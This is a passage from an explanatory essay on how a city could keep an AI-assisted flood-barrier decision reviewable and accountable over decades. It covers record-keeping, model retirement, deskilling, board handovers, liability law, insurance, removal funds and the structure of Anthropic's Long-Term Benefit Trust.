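The file already needs the forecast record and the discount rates by year. A later board also needs enough material to reconsider the choice.

| What to keep | River barrier example | What a later board could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and instructions the AI planner received | "Recommend the barrier with the lower expected cost" | Tell whether the planner answered the right question |
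| Its inputs | Tide records, building costs, the ocean model's output | Correct an error in one of them |
| The rejected options | The smaller barrier, and any design the planner ruled out early | Go back to an option that has become cheaper |
| The forecasts | A 30 per cent chance of a fast rise | Judge how good the planner's estimates were |
| The discount rate and the date from which years are counted | 3 per cent, counted from approval | Redo the comparison |
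| The triggers, with reasons | 7 centimetres, because construction takes eight years | Know when to act, or when the number is out of date |
| The model, or another way to rerun the analysis | A stored model and a separate cost program | Find out what a changed input does to the answer |

The last row is the hardest. If a board puts the old question to the newest model, the answer may differ from the old model's for reasons unrelated to the barrier. Ku and Siddiqui compared decisions on the same 50 cases by Llama 3.3 70B and by the replacement its hosting company recommended. The replacement reversed 19 of them. The comparison was an afterthought and the two models ran with different settings, so 38 per cent is not a general rate, but it is high enough to rule out treating a replacement's answer as the old model's.

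A model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how four language models chose start-ups to invest in, and returned to them a year later. Two had been retired, and another was no longer available through the route used for the test. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini concludes that organisations should repeat an audit whenever the model changes, and that every response should carry a record of the version that produced it.

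The simplest protection is to take the arithmetic out of the model. The barrier's expected cost takes one line of multiplication and addition, which an engineer could redo by hand a century from now. The board can require the planner to put all its calculations into an ordinary program that the city's engineers have run and understood, with the inputs in a plain table. The model is then left with only the judgements that no program captures, such as its reasons for leaving a design off the list.

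For that part, the board has to ask its questions while the model is still running. During the 60 days' notice, it could ask what the planner would recommend if the chance of a fast rise were 10, 50 or 70 per cent, if steel cost twice as much, or if the upgrade took twelve years to build. It should ask each question many times. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that even if 30 repeats all give the same answer, the true rate of different answers could still be as high as 11 per cent.

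The file should label the planner's explanations as text it produced, not as proof of why it chose an option. Ku and Siddiqui examined three runs of each case on two Llama models. The decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40.

### What the law and the developers preserve

Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 sets a minimum of only six months for the automatic logs under the provider's control, although the system's purpose or another law may require longer. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither article requires anyone to keep the model itself running.

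These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If a planner like the river board's fell under the Act, its provider could delete the logs long before the first review in year 3. It could delete the technical documents in year 10, just before the board needs them for the decision in year 11. Those documents also describe the system in general and don't include the advice it gave a particular city on a particular day. The board should therefore keep its own records for as long as the barrier stands, which would also cover any period in which someone could still bring a legal claim.

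Some developers have promised more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The company will also write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model. Keeping the weights means an old model could be brought back, but it does not give customers any right to use one. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to complete the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that it remains available to paying users as an exception.

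The promise lasts only as long as the company, which may not survive a century. The board would also need more than the weights. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, notes that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configurations and policies as well as the model. A planner that searched a live database of building costs would give different answers in year 11 even with identical weights.

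The city could instead use a model with downloadable weights and store them with the software and data. The city would then decide when to change the model, though it may have to accept a weaker planner. Someone would also have to test every year or two that the stored copy still works, since computers in year 20 may not run today's software.

Few organisations seem ready for this. One expert in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says that few utilities would be able to retrace an AI system's steps afterwards, from the material it used to the reasons for its actions. That is one person's view and not a survey, but at least one regulator lacks even a basic list of how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to submit an inventory of all their uses of AI, according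 to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Reconstructing a particular decision takes much more than an inventory, which only shows where AI is in use.

### Successors who have never done the work

A board can inherit a perfect file and still be unable to judge the decision it records. If AI planners do all the analysis for twelve years, the engineers advising the third board may never have compared two barriers themselves. They could follow every step of the analysis without noticing that one is missing.

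The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that using them erodes the skills people need to oversee them. It recommends that employers train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and preserve their skill in the underlying work. It is a position paper, so the evidence for its argument comes from studies of particular jobs.

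The best-known of these comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they began using it to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

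This was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The doctors also carried out many more examinations in the second period, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, experienced people can get worse at a task within months. But spotting a growth on a moving image takes quick attention, while checking a flood plan is slow work with time to look things up. The study also provides no direct evidence about people who never learned the task, who are the river city's bigger worry.

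Fogbank is a closer match for that worry. It is a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. A plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When the government needed more for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay to the first refurbished warhead at about a year.

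Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained why the recovered process still did not work at first. The material needed an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known the impurity was needed, so even their complete instructions would not have mentioned it.

The $69 million figure cannot be applied to a flood barrier, because Fogbank was secret and had a single maker, whereas engineers all over the world still design flood defences and the city could hire some. AI also played no part in the Fogbank loss. But every long project has local facts that nobody writes down because nobody knows they matter. Suppose the harbour gauge stands on a pier that sinks by a millimetre a year, and one technician has always corrected for this but never thought to mention it. Ten years after the technician retires, the gauge will overstate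 the rise in the sea by a centimetre, and a rise of only seven centimetres triggers construction.

The city can find such facts by having somebody new do the work while experienced engineers are still there to notice mistakes. At the British civil service's recent turnover rate, half of the engineers who had planned without AI would be gone in a little over seven years, so the city has to start during the first two boards' terms. Each new engineer could redo one part of the analysis unaided, such as the cost of the upgrade, and explain any difference from the planner's figure to somebody who did the job before the city used the planner.

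### A handover procedure

Hospitals have tested structured handovers more thoroughly than governments have. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014) followed nine children's hospitals that trained junior doctors to present each patient's information in a fixed order, ending with the incoming doctor repeating back the main points. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The programme combined several changes, so the repetition may explain only part of the improvement. Doctors also learn within hours whether a handover went wrong, much sooner than a river board will.

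The river board could use the following procedure at each change of membership.

1. Six months before the change, an engineer from outside the city tries to recalculate the staged plan's £600 million expected cost using only the file. Anything the engineer has to ask about goes into the file.
2. The outgoing members write down what they are least sure of and what evidence would change their minds. This gives their successors permission to disagree.
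3. The incoming members study the evidence and record their own forecast of the sea-level rise before they open the old one.
4. Old and new members spend a day working through an invented emergency, such as a failed gate during a storm, with the AI planner switched off.
5. The incoming members take a test with the file open in front of them.
6. The tide service confirms in writing that its copy of the triggers matches the board's.

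The test should check whether people can use the plan, not just recite it. Three questions would cover most of what matters at the first handover.

- The average high tide in years 7 to 11 turns out to be 8 centimetres above the baseline, and the board does nothing. What happens? (Design and construction go ahead, because stopping them requires a vote.)
- New research puts the chance of a fast rise at 70 per cent. Should the city have built the full barrier, and what should it do now? (At 70 per cent the full barrier would have been cheaper. But the city has already spent the £500 million, so only the upgrade's future costs and benefits count.)
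- One page of the file contains a deliberate mistake. Where is it? (The page gives the present value of the £600 million upgrade as £432 million at 3 per cent. It should be £332 million.)

An outside engineer should mark the answers, because an outgoing board could otherwise write a test that only its allies would pass. If several members get the same question wrong, that part of the file is probably unclear, and staff should rewrite it first.

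Nobody can remove an elected member for failing, but the board could adopt a rule that it will not change or cancel a trigger until most of its members have passed. Maintenance, flood closures and any upgrade the tides had already triggered would continue in the meantime.

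## Keeping someone answerable after the decision-makers leave

A good handover helps the sixth river board understand why the city built the smaller barrier, but it doesn't establish who is accountable to residents if the barrier fails. Suppose the sea rises fast, the upgrade comes late, and a flood in year 20 ruins several thousand homes. The residents will want somebody to explain what happened, take the blame if the decision was careless, repair the defences and pay for the damage.

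An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and people have no way to make anyone explain, repair or pay for it. Each of these can fail separately. An insurer may pay in full although nobody explains the error, or a retired official may explain everything and accept the blame but have no money or authority to put anything right.

| What residents want | Who could provide it in year 3 | Who is left in year 20 |
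|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The first board and the AI planner's operator | Anyone who can make sense of the file |
| Somebody to blame | The first board, whose members can lose their seats | Retired people, some of whom may have died |
| Repairs | The first board | The sixth board, if it has the money |
| Compensation | The operator, its insurer or the city | Usually the city's taxpayers |

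### Many hands and learning machines

Finding someone to blame is difficult even when everyone involved is still in their jobs. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Each contributor to the barrier decision could truthfully say that their part was small, including the scientists behind the ocean model, the company that trained the planner, the employee who wrote its instructions, the engineers who checked the costs and the members who voted.

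Blaming only the organisation does not solve this, as Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, because it treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent, and individuals still have to carry out the reforms. People are usually responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson argues that this standard applies to more people than it seems to, provided investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. For example, no single person caused all the damage from a huge oil spill, but somebody skipped a particular safety check. Ignorance is a weaker excuse than officials tend to assume, because a competent manager should expect common kinds of fault without having to predict the exact one. Plausible wrong numbers in AI-written documents are now a common fault, so a board that approved an AI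 planner's cost estimate without checking it could not excuse itself by saying that nobody foresaw that particular mistake.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a new problem for responsibility, which requires control. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it runs, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer built the lift properly and could not have foreseen this. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

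Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, consider it too narrow to focus only on gaps in blame. They also describe doctors who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient, citizens who cannot get an explanation from a public agency, and engineers who do not see preventing harm as their job. These gaps can also occur with software that does not learn, and in ordinary bureaucracies.

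Others reply that people decide who is responsible for a technology. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) argues that the idea of a machine for which no human can answer misunderstands both responsibility and how people develop technology. People choose whether to use a machine they can't fully predict, and they can also choose who will answer for it. Precedents include strict liability, under which a company has to pay for some harms it could not have prevented.

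Johnson's reply is convincing for repair and compensation, since a city can assign both by contract before it uses the planner. It is less convincing for blame, because making a company pay for an unforeseeable error does not show that the company did anything wrong. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine could relieve people of the burden of tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. That may comfort the person choosing, but somebody would still have to repair the wall after a household floods.

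### Naming the person in advance

Thompson proposes investigating a failure, separating individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works, and then giving named people the duty to watch for those faults and correct them. If the organisation fails again, everyone knows who had that duty.

The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and its report contains phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that readers cannot tell from such phrases who failed to share the information, and so which job to redesign. The commission's chairs avoided assigning blame because they thought a list of culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility.

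Accountability for an AI-assisted decision has to begin before anyone reviews the system's output. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that by then, others have already settled the important questions, such as what the system should optimise and which trade-offs it may make. The river board should therefore name the official who approves the planner's instructions as well as the members who approve its recommendation. It should also name one office, such as the city's chief engineer, that must answer if the tides reach the trigger and no one acts. Each new holder of that office would accept the duty in writing.

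### What twenty years change

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* defines a responsibility gap as a case where someone is responsible for an act but nobody can hold them to account. The definition fits cases with long delays well, because the first board remains responsible for its choice after its members retire or die.

Companies disappear too. If a supplier has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, it has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 years (0.95²⁰) and a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100. The planning model will have been retired long before either date, so residents will not be able to question it. Standards also change. A later board may use a much lower discount rate, or refuse to accept a risk to wildlife that the first board barely considered.

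### Voters and prevention

Elections are the usual way to hold public overseers to account, but they seem to give poor incentives for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in 3,141 US counties over five elections from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparing for disasters.

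Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, at a cost of around $27,000 per extra vote. The effect came entirely from direct payments to people, such as compensation for lost crops. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although the study estimates that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total.

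Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the long delay before a disaster does not fully explain why they reward prevention so little, and giving overseers longer terms might not help much. The estimates come from past spending, not an experiment. Governments also tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar spent on prevention would probably prevent less than $15 of damage. But even half that return would justify much more prevention than voters rewarded.

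Later research is somewhat hopeful. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino suggesting that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, rather than because they have never experienced a disaster. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. Both findings are compatible with the election results, since people may support flood walls without basing their votes on them.

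The concern may also fade. In surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller. The river city would still be unwise to count on memories of one flood to get an upgrade built 20 years later.

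### How far legal claims reach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that go on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. They must also sue within 10 years of the product's release, or within 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

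Suppose the river city were in the EU and its planner went on sale in the year the board approved the barrier. The outer limit would pass in year 10, 10 years before the flood. A substantial modification starts a new 10-year period, and according to DataGuidance this can include a change that results from an AI system's continuous learning. But the operator retires the planner after two years, so even a change on its last day would extend the limit only to year 12. The 25-year limit seems to be meant for illnesses that develop slowly after exposure, and would probably not help someone first injured by a flood in year 20.

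The directive compensates only harm to individuals, so the city could not use it to recover its own losses. Someone else may claim on residents' behalf where the law allows, and an insurer that has paid them may be able to take over their claims. The claimant must prove that the planner was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The disclosure rule gives companies a reason to explain themselves, but it covers only evidence they still have.

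Britain has gone further for unsafe homes. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the *Building Safety Act 2022* gave people 15 years to bring certain claims over defective buildings, and 30 years for many claims that arose before the change. Collyer Bristow notes that the standard limit for building contracts had long been six years, or 12 for those under seal, and that the 30-year periods raise fundamental questions of fairness to defendants. A builder that lawfully threw away its records after ten years could now face a claim in year 29 without records to use in its defence. Under the Act, courts must dismiss a revived claim if allowing it would breach the defendant's human rights.

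In May 2025 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the longer periods apply to past work. This makes it easier for developers who have paid to fix unsafe homes to recover the cost from the firms that did the defective work (Greenwood, 2025). The Act also lets a court hold associated companies liable for a dissolved building company's work, and a court made the first such order in 2024. A similar rule for AI suppliers would help, since a supplier could otherwise avoid claims by setting up a separate company for each model and closing it when the model is retired.

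### Holding back pay

Banks delay part of a senior employee's bonus so that they can cancel it if the employee's decisions turn out badly. Until recently, UK rules required delays of up to seven years for the highest-paid senior managers, plus 6 to 12 months before they could sell any shares they received, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The regulator first proposed cutting the seven years to five, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25*. But A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* explains that under the final rule, the minimum since 16 October 2025 has been four years for everyone whose job can expose a bank to serious risk, and senior managers can receive instalments from the start instead of waiting three years for the first.

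If a bank pays a £400,000 bonus in four equal yearly instalments, it has only £100,000 left to withhold after three years. It may also be able to recover money already paid. British rules introduced from 2015 required banks to be able to take back bonuses for at least seven years, and for up to ten if a senior manager was under investigation.

Many bad loans go wrong within that time, but a bad barrier may take longer to fail. With a four-year delay, the first river board's members would receive their last instalment just as they left, 16 years before the flood. The city could still use delayed pay to improve how the board works, for example by releasing the final instalment only after the file has passed the outside engineer's check at the handover.

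### Letting later people set the reward

The sixth board could instead decide whether the first one deserves a reward, because it is easier to see what was useful afterwards than to predict it. Since 2021, a blockchain project called Optimism has run a small version of this, paying developers for software that a panel judges to have been useful already.

Long delays make such rewards worth less to the overseer than they cost the city. A £1 million prize in year 20 would cost the city £554,000 today if its money earned 3 per cent a year. An overseer who discounts future income at 7 per cent a year would value the same prize at only £258,000, even if certain to win it. The city could let winners leave the prize to their families or a charity, though this would not shorten the delay.

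Later judges might also reward luck. If the sea rises slowly, the smaller barrier will look like a good choice even if the first board made it carelessly. The prize should therefore depend on the quality of the board's forecasts and records as well as on the outcome.

### Insurance for old harms

Insurance can pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way for society to share such costs. Insurance also gives an outsider a reason to look for problems now, because an insurer that may have to pay for a flood will want to inspect the gates before setting a price.

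However, insurers usually sell this cover one year at a time, and can raise the price or stop offering it as the danger grows. Professional insurance for engineers generally covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the work took place. An engineering firm that closes in year 8 needs to keep buying cover for its old work, or no insurer will cover a claim made in year 20.

Asbestos cases show how hard it can be to find the right insurer decades later. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often takes more than 30 years to appear, and by then the employer may no longer exist. In 2011, British insurers set up an office to help people trace former employers' policies. Since 2014, a levy on insurers has paid for compensation when a patient can find neither the employer nor its insurer. EU countries can use similar schemes for defective products when the liable company is insolvent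 or no longer exists, though the EU prefers that these schemes not rely on public money.

A levy on companies that sell AI systems for long-lived public projects could work in the same way. It would compensate people even if the company that sold the system had closed, but careful companies would pay for the mistakes of careless ones unless the levy was higher for riskier systems.

### A fund to remove the barrier

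Some future costs are certain enough for a city to save for them. Nuclear operators put money aside while a reactor is earning revenue, because somebody will have to dismantle it after it shuts down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes reactor owners report on these funds at least every two years. It generally lets them assume the money will grow by at most 2 per cent a year after inflation.

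Britain's experience shows why that assumption matters. The country has a separate fund to pay for closing eight nuclear power stations, but cost estimates rose and the fund's investments did not keep pace. The government added about £5 billion to the fund in 2020–21.

Suppose that removing the river barrier will cost £200 million in year 100, in today's prices. If the fund earns a real return r, the city has to put in

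200 ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰⁰.

This is £27.6 million at 2 per cent and £10.4 million at 3 per cent. If the first board assumes 3 per cent and the fund earns 2, the £10.4 million will grow to only £75 million. The table shows how much a later board would have to add if it discovered the mistake and the return stayed at 2 per cent.

| When a board finds the mistake | What the fund holds | Top-up needed |
|---|---|---|
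| At once | £10m | £17m |
| Year 20 | £15m | £26m |
| Year 60 | £34m | £56m |
| Year 100 | £75m | £125m |

Other small errors have similar effects. An investment manager who charged half a per cent a year would reduce a 3 per cent return to 2.5, and the city would have to put in £16.9 million at the start. If construction costs rose by 1 per cent a year more than other prices, removal would cost £541 million, and the city would have to put in £75 million at the start with a 2 per cent return.

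The first board should assume a low return and have an independent actuary check the fund every five or ten years. But if the assumption is too cautious, today's residents will give up money the fund doesn't need. For example, if the city puts in £27.6 million and earns 3 per cent a year, it will have £531 million in year 100, far more than it needs. Part of any lasting surplus could be returned before then, following the actuary's reviews.

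A later board will also be tempted to borrow from the fund. If it took £5 million in year 10 and never repaid it, the fund would have £30 million less in year 100, assuming a 2 per cent return. The city therefore needs to put the money where the board cannot withdraw it, for example in a trust.

Saving works much less well for a disaster that may never happen. To cover the £3,000 million flood in year 20, the city would have to set aside over £2,000 million today at a 2 per cent return, several times the price of either barrier. It needs a working barrier instead, and insurance for some of the remaining risk.

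### Judging the decision by what people knew

People who know a disaster happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. In 1995, the psychologists Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this with a fictional city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the people who made the choice without knowing the result, 24 per cent thought the risk justified the precaution, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had followed found the city negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

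The first river board could easily face the same unfair judgement. If the chance of a fast rise is 30 per cent and the upgrade is reliable, the smaller barrier is cheaper on average. Of ten cities that made this choice at the same odds, about seven would save £200 million each and three would pay an extra £132 million each. Residents of those three cities may simply conclude that their board chose the wrong barrier.

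To be fair, reviewers should judge whether the decision made sense given what the board knew and what a reasonable check would have revealed. Warning reviewers about hindsight doesn't seem to work, so they should come from elsewhere and receive the old file without later tide readings. Staff could remove the city's name and mix the case with similar ones that turned out well. An outside engineer could also write an assessment at the time of approval, before anyone knows the outcome.

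The European directive makes a similar allowance. A company can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may withdraw this defence for some products. A product is also not defective merely because someone later sells a better one. This matters for AI because a planner in year 20 might find in minutes an error that nobody could have found in year 0. But if the first board could have spent a few pounds to have a second model check the costs and didn't, it should answer for that.

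This protection should apply only to blame. The sixth board should repair the barrier using everything it now knows, and residents should receive help without having to prove that the first board was careless. Former members will also find it easier to explain their mistakes candidly if residents' compensation doesn't depend on finding them at fault.

### Whether concern for the far future is a distraction

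AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, objects to giving distant outcomes so much attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise arguments that multiply a tiny chance of catastrophe by an enormous number of future people. The result makes any present injustice look trivial, even though the probability is little more than a guess. They add that this focus suits AI companies, which can appear responsible by funding research on remote dangers while avoiding accountability for harms they are causing now.

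Loi and colleagues' criticism is strongest against calculations in which the number of future people outweighs everything else. The case for the barrier does not depend on such a calculation, because it concerns one city, a known kind of danger and a discounted cost. They also accept that future people matter, and they want today's decisions about AI to leave behind institutions that can cope with whatever comes.

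Promises about the distant future are easy to make. An AI company can pledge to support the city for a century without spending anything this year. A deposit of £27.6 million, an insurance policy or a named engineer with a duty to act is harder to fake, because each requires someone to commit money or take on a duty now. The board should also check whether the operator corrects errors today. If the board can't get an explanation for a wrong figure while the planner is still running, its successors are unlikely to get one in year 20.

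## Setting up trusts and other lasting bodies

The river city needs to prevent any board from borrowing from the barrier's removal fund, and a trust would do that. A trust could also oversee the AI planner as boards and models change. But its members will retire too, perhaps dozens of them over a century, and with each replacement the members may forget more of what the city created the trust to do.

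### What keeps a body to its purpose

The founders first write down the trust's purpose. If it is too narrow, such as checking one named model, the trust's work ends when the operator retires that model two years later. If it is as broad as "protecting the city", the trustees can justify almost anything and nobody can show that they have failed.

The founders then decide who chooses new members and who can remove bad ones. Members who pick their own successors don't owe their seats to politicians or suppliers, but they may keep picking people who think as they do. A body that has to ask the people it oversees for its budget has a reason to go easy on them. The body needs a right to information, or it will see only what those people choose to send.

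The body also needs rules that let somebody amend its terms when circumstances change and let somebody take its members to court if they ignore those terms. A careless amendment rule can undo the other terms. If the next board can delete the body's purpose by a simple vote, the purpose gives little protection against that board.

### Purpose trusts and control by the dead

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, called beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Charities are the most familiar kind, and a public official can enforce their purposes. English courts have refused to enforce most other purpose trusts since the early nineteenth century, largely because nobody would have standing to enforce the trustees' duties. The US state of Delaware allows them by statute and lets the founder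 specify in the founding document who may enforce them.

Judges have also long limited how far ahead an owner can control property. The rule against perpetuities, which English courts developed from a 1682 case, cancels a gift if the recipient's right to it might begin too far in the future. The classic limit is 21 years after the death of a person who was alive when the gift was made. A gift of a house to "my first descendant to become a doctor" fails because that descendant might qualify a century from now. The usual justification is that the dead cannot learn or change their minds, so the living should not have to follow their instructions indefinitely.

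Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tested how much the law would allow. His will locked up most of a large fortune to grow until every son, grandson and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. Parliament was alarmed and restricted such arrangements in 1800. By the time the trust ended in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the growth.

The limits are looser now. England allows 125 years for most new trusts, and Delaware abolished the rule in 1995 for trusts that hold personal property, such as company shares. English charities can last indefinitely. A private purpose trust in England usually can't run beyond 21 years, even where the courts accept it, so an English river city would do better to set up a charity or ask for a statute. It would have a good case for charitable status, because a 1601 law that still guides English courts lists the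 repair of "sea-banks" as a charitable purpose.

Under a doctrine called cy-près, courts can redirect a charity's money to a purpose close to the original if that one becomes impossible or, in some countries, plainly out of date. If the city stopped using AI planners, for instance, a court might let the trust check the city's flood planning in some other way.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

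Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a purpose trust power over its own board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which they helped design as the company's outside lawyers. The trust and the company share the purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023, the trustees could elect one of the five directors, and this was to rise in stages to three.

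Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October for its stock-market listing, updates that account. The trust's special Class T share now lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors, but it carries no vote on other stockholder business and no right to profits.

The five trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company. Trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly, and Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. Morley and colleagues say the terms are short so that trustees re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a colleague who causes trouble.

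Turnover has been quick. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still in office in October 2026, when there were four trustees and one empty seat.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

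The trust oversees an AI developer and does not review individual AI decisions. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. It influences the developer by choosing directors and giving advice. If the river planner ran on a Claude model and recommended the wrong barrier, the trustees would not be involved in checking that recommendation.

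### The founders' share

The filing also describes a second special share, Class F, which goes to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The 2023 account does not mention this share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder business, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Like Class T, it gives no right to profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a founder could therefore give away nearly all their ordinary stock and keep a say in that vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes.

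Class T has no end date. Class F ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. This limits the founders' control, but only loosely, because five of the seven have to leave first. If each founder independently had a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, Class F would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10 years and about an even chance of lasting 20.

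According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms once Class F is gone, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time. Nobody could then replace the whole board in a single annual election. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers. The filing also covers what happens if the trust's Class T share goes away. The stated goal is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to them.

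### Whether stockholders should be able to overrule the trust

Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this could leave the trust unable to do anything the stockholders dislike, and criticises Anthropic for not having published the details needed to settle the question. Shortly before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) was still criticising the trust's undisclosed terms. loops did not find the stockholder override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

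The founders' share makes it harder for outside investors to override the trust. If the override depends on general voting power, everyone except the founders has at most 49.9 per cent, so no majority is possible without the founders' Class F shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust together with the employees, who receive a special share class. If so, the people who run the company have gained more control over the override.

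Anthropic justifies the failsafe on the grounds that the trust is an experiment, and few people get something like this right on the first attempt. The majority required to change the trust rises as the trust gains power, so changing it gets harder as experience accumulates. Another reason for the failsafe is that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so foolish or corrupt trustees might otherwise keep control for as long as they kept electing one another. The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust in court, but a court can only hold trustees to the trust's terms, and those terms may be the problem.

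Some failsafe is therefore sensible, but the wrong people control this one. The trust exists partly to restrain the company when safety conflicts with profit, and stockholders, founders and employees may all have money at stake in such a conflict. An outside judge or regulator would be a safer choice.

### Danish foundations

Denmark's industrial foundations have that kind of outside check. An industrial foundation owns a company, usually with voting control, and spends its share of the profits on purposes set out in a charter. The founder gives up the assets for good. A public authority supervises the foundation and must approve important changes to its charter.

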